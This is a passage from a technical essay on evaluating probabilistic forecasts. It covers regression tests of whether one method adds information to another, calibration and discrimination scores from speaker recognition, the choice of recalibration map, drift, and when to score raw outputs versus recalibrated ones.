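A new method can also be valuable because it knows something that the baseline does not, even if it is no better overall. To test for this, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on both methods' log-odds:

log-odds of "yes" = c + a × (baseline's log-odds) + b × (new method's log-odds)

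If b is zero, someone who already has the baseline's forecast gains nothing from the new one. Because the regression fits both a and b, it doesn't matter whether either method is underconfident or overconfident. A new method that only multiplies the baseline's log-odds by a constant doesn't improve the fit.

In the worked example, a is 3.90 and b is 1.39. When the methods favor the same answer, they are right on 240 of 260 questions, and the regression gives that answer 92%. Adding the new method to the recalibrated baseline lowers the log score from 0.562 to 0.415, a gain of 0.147. Adding the baseline to the recalibrated new method gains 0.085. Each method clearly adds to the other, even though the same data could not show which is better alone. The regression is the relevant test for a developer who plans to run both methods and pool them, but one who plans to replace the baseline needs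 the direct comparison.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applies the regression to 370,972 language-model forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions, with market prices as the baseline. (The researchers also develop forecasting systems.) The coefficient b was too noisy for ranking models. When the researchers estimated it on two random halves of the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

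The improvement in log score is a steadier measure when pooled over many models, but it needs a correction because adding even a useless forecast to a regression improves the fit to past outcomes. This improvement averages about 1/(2N) for N questions, or 0.001 for 400 questions and 0.005 for 100. Subtracting this amount cut the models' average gain over the market price from 0.0046 to 0.0012. When the researchers fitted the regression on half of one round's questions and scored it on the other half, the gain was about −0.001.

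For human superforecasters, the same correction reduced the gain only from 0.109 to 0.091, which suggests the method can detect added information. But the human result comes from a single round in which 23 people answered about 28 questions each, too few to hold any out. On the questions the superforecasters answered, their lead over the models was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

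Vaticinus Research also examines a simpler measure, which subtracts the market's Brier score from each model's. If every model answers the same questions, this subtracts the same number from each score and doesn't change the ranking.

Some gains in the regression do not come from new information about the event. Two runs of the same model can each improve on the other because combining them averages out noise. The regression also allows only a linear correction to the baseline's log-odds. If the baseline is accurate in the middle of the range but underconfident near the ends, a method that copies it and moves only the extreme forecasts closer to 0 or 1 will improve the fit. Applying isotonic regression to the baseline first would remove the copy's advantage. The regression also rescales each method's forecasts, so a badly overconfident method can pass, and the analyst should publish its raw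 score too.

### How speaker recognition reports both scores

Researchers in speaker recognition have long reported scores with and without the effect of miscalibration. To help judge whether two recordings are of the same person, their systems output a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the recordings are if one person made both than if two people did. A phone bank, a police search and a court start from very different prior odds, and each can combine the ratio with its own.

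The standard score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + ½ × average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) is the log score in base 2 for someone who starts from even odds. An uninformative system, which always returns a likelihood ratio of 1, has a Cllr of 1. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) showed how to split Cllr into a discrimination part and a calibration part, and demonstrated the method on three systems from a public evaluation. The discrimination part, called the minimum Cllr, is the Cllr that remains after isotonic regression. The calibration part is the difference between the original Cllr and this minimum.

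The worked example would look like this in their format, with "yes" standing for "same speaker".

| | Actual Cllr | Minimum Cllr | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.913 | 0.811 | 0.101 |
| New method | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.019 |

In the table, the new method leads by 0.172 as delivered and by 0.089 after ideal recalibration. *A discriminative condition-aware backend for speaker verification* (2019) plots both kinds of result together, with a bar for the actual cost and a black line inside it for the minimum. Changing a system's random seed (the arbitrary starting point for training) had a large effect on calibration but not on discrimination. A researcher who trained each system once and compared only actual costs could have mistaken a lucky seed for a better design.

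The field needs both numbers because calibration often fails in new conditions. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) write in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* that a system can separate speakers well on unfamiliar recordings and still make decisions that are worse than random, because the recording conditions shift and stretch its scores. The usual remedy is to adjust the scores with a slope and an offset fitted on similar recordings, which amounts to Platt scaling.

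The minimum Cllr is an ideal that a real correction may not reach. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), a test of a system for use in criminal cases, reports the minimum and notes that calculating it involves training and testing on the same data. This is often tolerable in speaker recognition because a modest set of recordings yields many pairs. But Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, recall that the organisers of a 2010 evaluation underestimated how many trials they needed, and conclude that both calibration and evaluation require very large data sets. A forecasting benchmark with a few hundred questions should therefore use the same two-column format but put held-out scores in the second column.

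### Too few questions, or too flexible a map

A recalibration map that fits badly leaves miscalibration behind, so the most miscalibrated method still looks worse than it should. The best evidence on this for language-model forecasts comes from Alur and colleagues, who corrected the AIA system's forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions in several ways. For the middle column, they fitted each map to all the benchmark's questions except the one being scored, and for the last column, they used an older benchmark.

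| Correction | Brier score, fitted on the same benchmark | Brier score, fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line fitted to the probabilities | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The uncorrected score was 0.1140. Platt scaling lost about half its benefit when it was fitted on questions from outside the benchmark, and isotonic regression lost almost all of it. The straight-line correction helped least when fitted on questions from the same benchmark, but it kept most of that small benefit when fitted on outside questions.

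The choice of recalibration map could decide a close comparison. Suppose a new component lowered the uncorrected score from 0.1140 to 0.1090. The uncorrected new version would beat the simpler system corrected with isotonic regression (0.1097) or with Platt scaling fitted elsewhere (0.1104), but lose to it corrected with Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark (0.1071). Correcting the new version in the same way makes the comparison fairer. But a weak map still favours whichever version needed less correction, so the author should use the map that does best on held-out questions, or show the result for more than one map.

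Even two recalibration parameters can be hard to estimate precisely. Guthrie and Franck calculate the probability that a set of forecasts is calibrated, given the outcomes. For one set of hockey forecasts, lowering the required probability of calibration from 99% to 95% let them widen the range of the forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%. The game results could not firmly rule out either version, although the two would look very different to a bettor.

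*Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) describes a recalibration method for questions with several possible answers. The method gives every answer except one its own slope and shift. It therefore has 6 parameters for four answers and 18 for ten, and needs far more data than temperature scaling. The paper also provides a test of whether forecasts need recalibrating, which compares how well the original and recalibrated probabilities fit the outcomes.

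Using a miscalibration test to decide which methods to correct would be a mistake. In the worked example, the test statistic for yes-or-no questions is 56 for the baseline and 10.6 for the new method, and anything above 6.0 counts as evidence of miscalibration. With a quarter as many questions and the same percentages, the new method's statistic would be 2.6. An author relying on the test would then correct only the baseline and miss the new method's underconfidence. Correcting every method avoids this problem.

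### Mixed sources, repeated questions and drift

Recalibrating with a single correction for the whole benchmark can miss biases that cancel out across question sources. Suppose a baseline assigns 70% to every question from two sources with equally many questions, and the events happen 60% of the time for one source and 80% for the other. Because 70% matches the overall frequency, Platt scaling changes nothing and the Brier score stays at 0.21. A new method that assigns 60% to questions from the first source and 80% to those from the second scores 0.20. Its gain survives recalibration, even though it comes only from distinguishing the two sources. A test of whether the new method reasons better about events should therefore correct the baseline separately for each source, as in Murphy's version of Platt scaling.

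Repeated questions make a dataset look larger than it is. Murphy's 791 scored outcomes came from 355 distinct questions, since one question about a share price might resolve after 7, 30 and 90 days. If the price jumps in the first week, all three outcomes may be the same. The split and the bootstrap should therefore both treat all versions of a question as one unit. Different companies' share prices can also move together, so questions about them may need to be grouped by week.

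Biases can also change over time, as they apparently did on Metaculus. A random split mixes early and late questions, so the map fits the average bias of the whole period. This is acceptable for testing whether the forecasts contained more information, although a bias that reversed halfway through would survive the correction. But it can overstate how well someone could have corrected the forecasts at the time. Testing that requires fitting each map on earlier questions and scoring it on later ones. The gap between the two results shows how much drift matters.

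### The case for scoring raw outputs

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, make a strong case against relying too heavily on recalibrated scores. Users act on the probabilities they receive, and probabilities with a better proper score lead to better decisions on average, for the mix of decisions that the score represents. It doesn't matter to the user whether the advantage came from calibration or discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos would therefore compare systems by proper scores of their actual outputs and use calibration measures only to diagnose problems during development. When nobody can change the system, they see no practical use for reporting calibration.

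A method also deserves credit for being calibrated without labelled data. Fitting a map requires past outcomes from similar questions, and a user with a new kind of question has none. For example, Ferrer and colleagues built a speaker-recognition system that adjusts its own calibration to the length and apparent conditions of each recording, which greatly improved calibration on some unseen datasets. An evaluation that fitted a new map to each of those datasets would have erased most of that benefit.

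The objection holds for choosing between finished systems, but it does not justify drawing conclusions about knowledge from raw scores. A researcher who reports that debate between agents, a longer search or a second model improves forecasts is usually making a claim about what caused the improvement. If a two-parameter formula applied to the old system would have done as well, other developers should use the formula, which takes almost no compute. Ferrer and Ramos define calibration loss as the improvement that a recalibration stage would bring, and they recommend adding such a stage to a miscalibrated system during development, so by their standard a miscalibrated baseline without one is unfinished.

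Authors can avoid most of the dispute by saying which claim they are making and using the score that fits it.

| Claim | Scores to compare |
|---|---|
| The new system gives users better probabilities | Proper scores of the outputs as delivered |
| The new system is better informed than the baseline | Proper scores after the same kind of held-out recalibration for both |
| The new system knows something the baseline does not | Held-out log score of the recalibrated baseline, with and without the new forecasts |

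A correction that developers build into a system before the test counts as part of the output users receive. The AIA system's √3 multiplier counts because its developers took the number from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the test questions. A correction fitted on the test's outcomes does not count, since no user could have had it before the outcomes were known.

A company with a few hundred resolved questions of its own can recalibrate any system it buys, so it should choose by the recalibrated scores. Preferably, those scores should come from recalibration maps fitted on about the same number of questions as the company has. A company with no past outcomes should choose by the raw scores.
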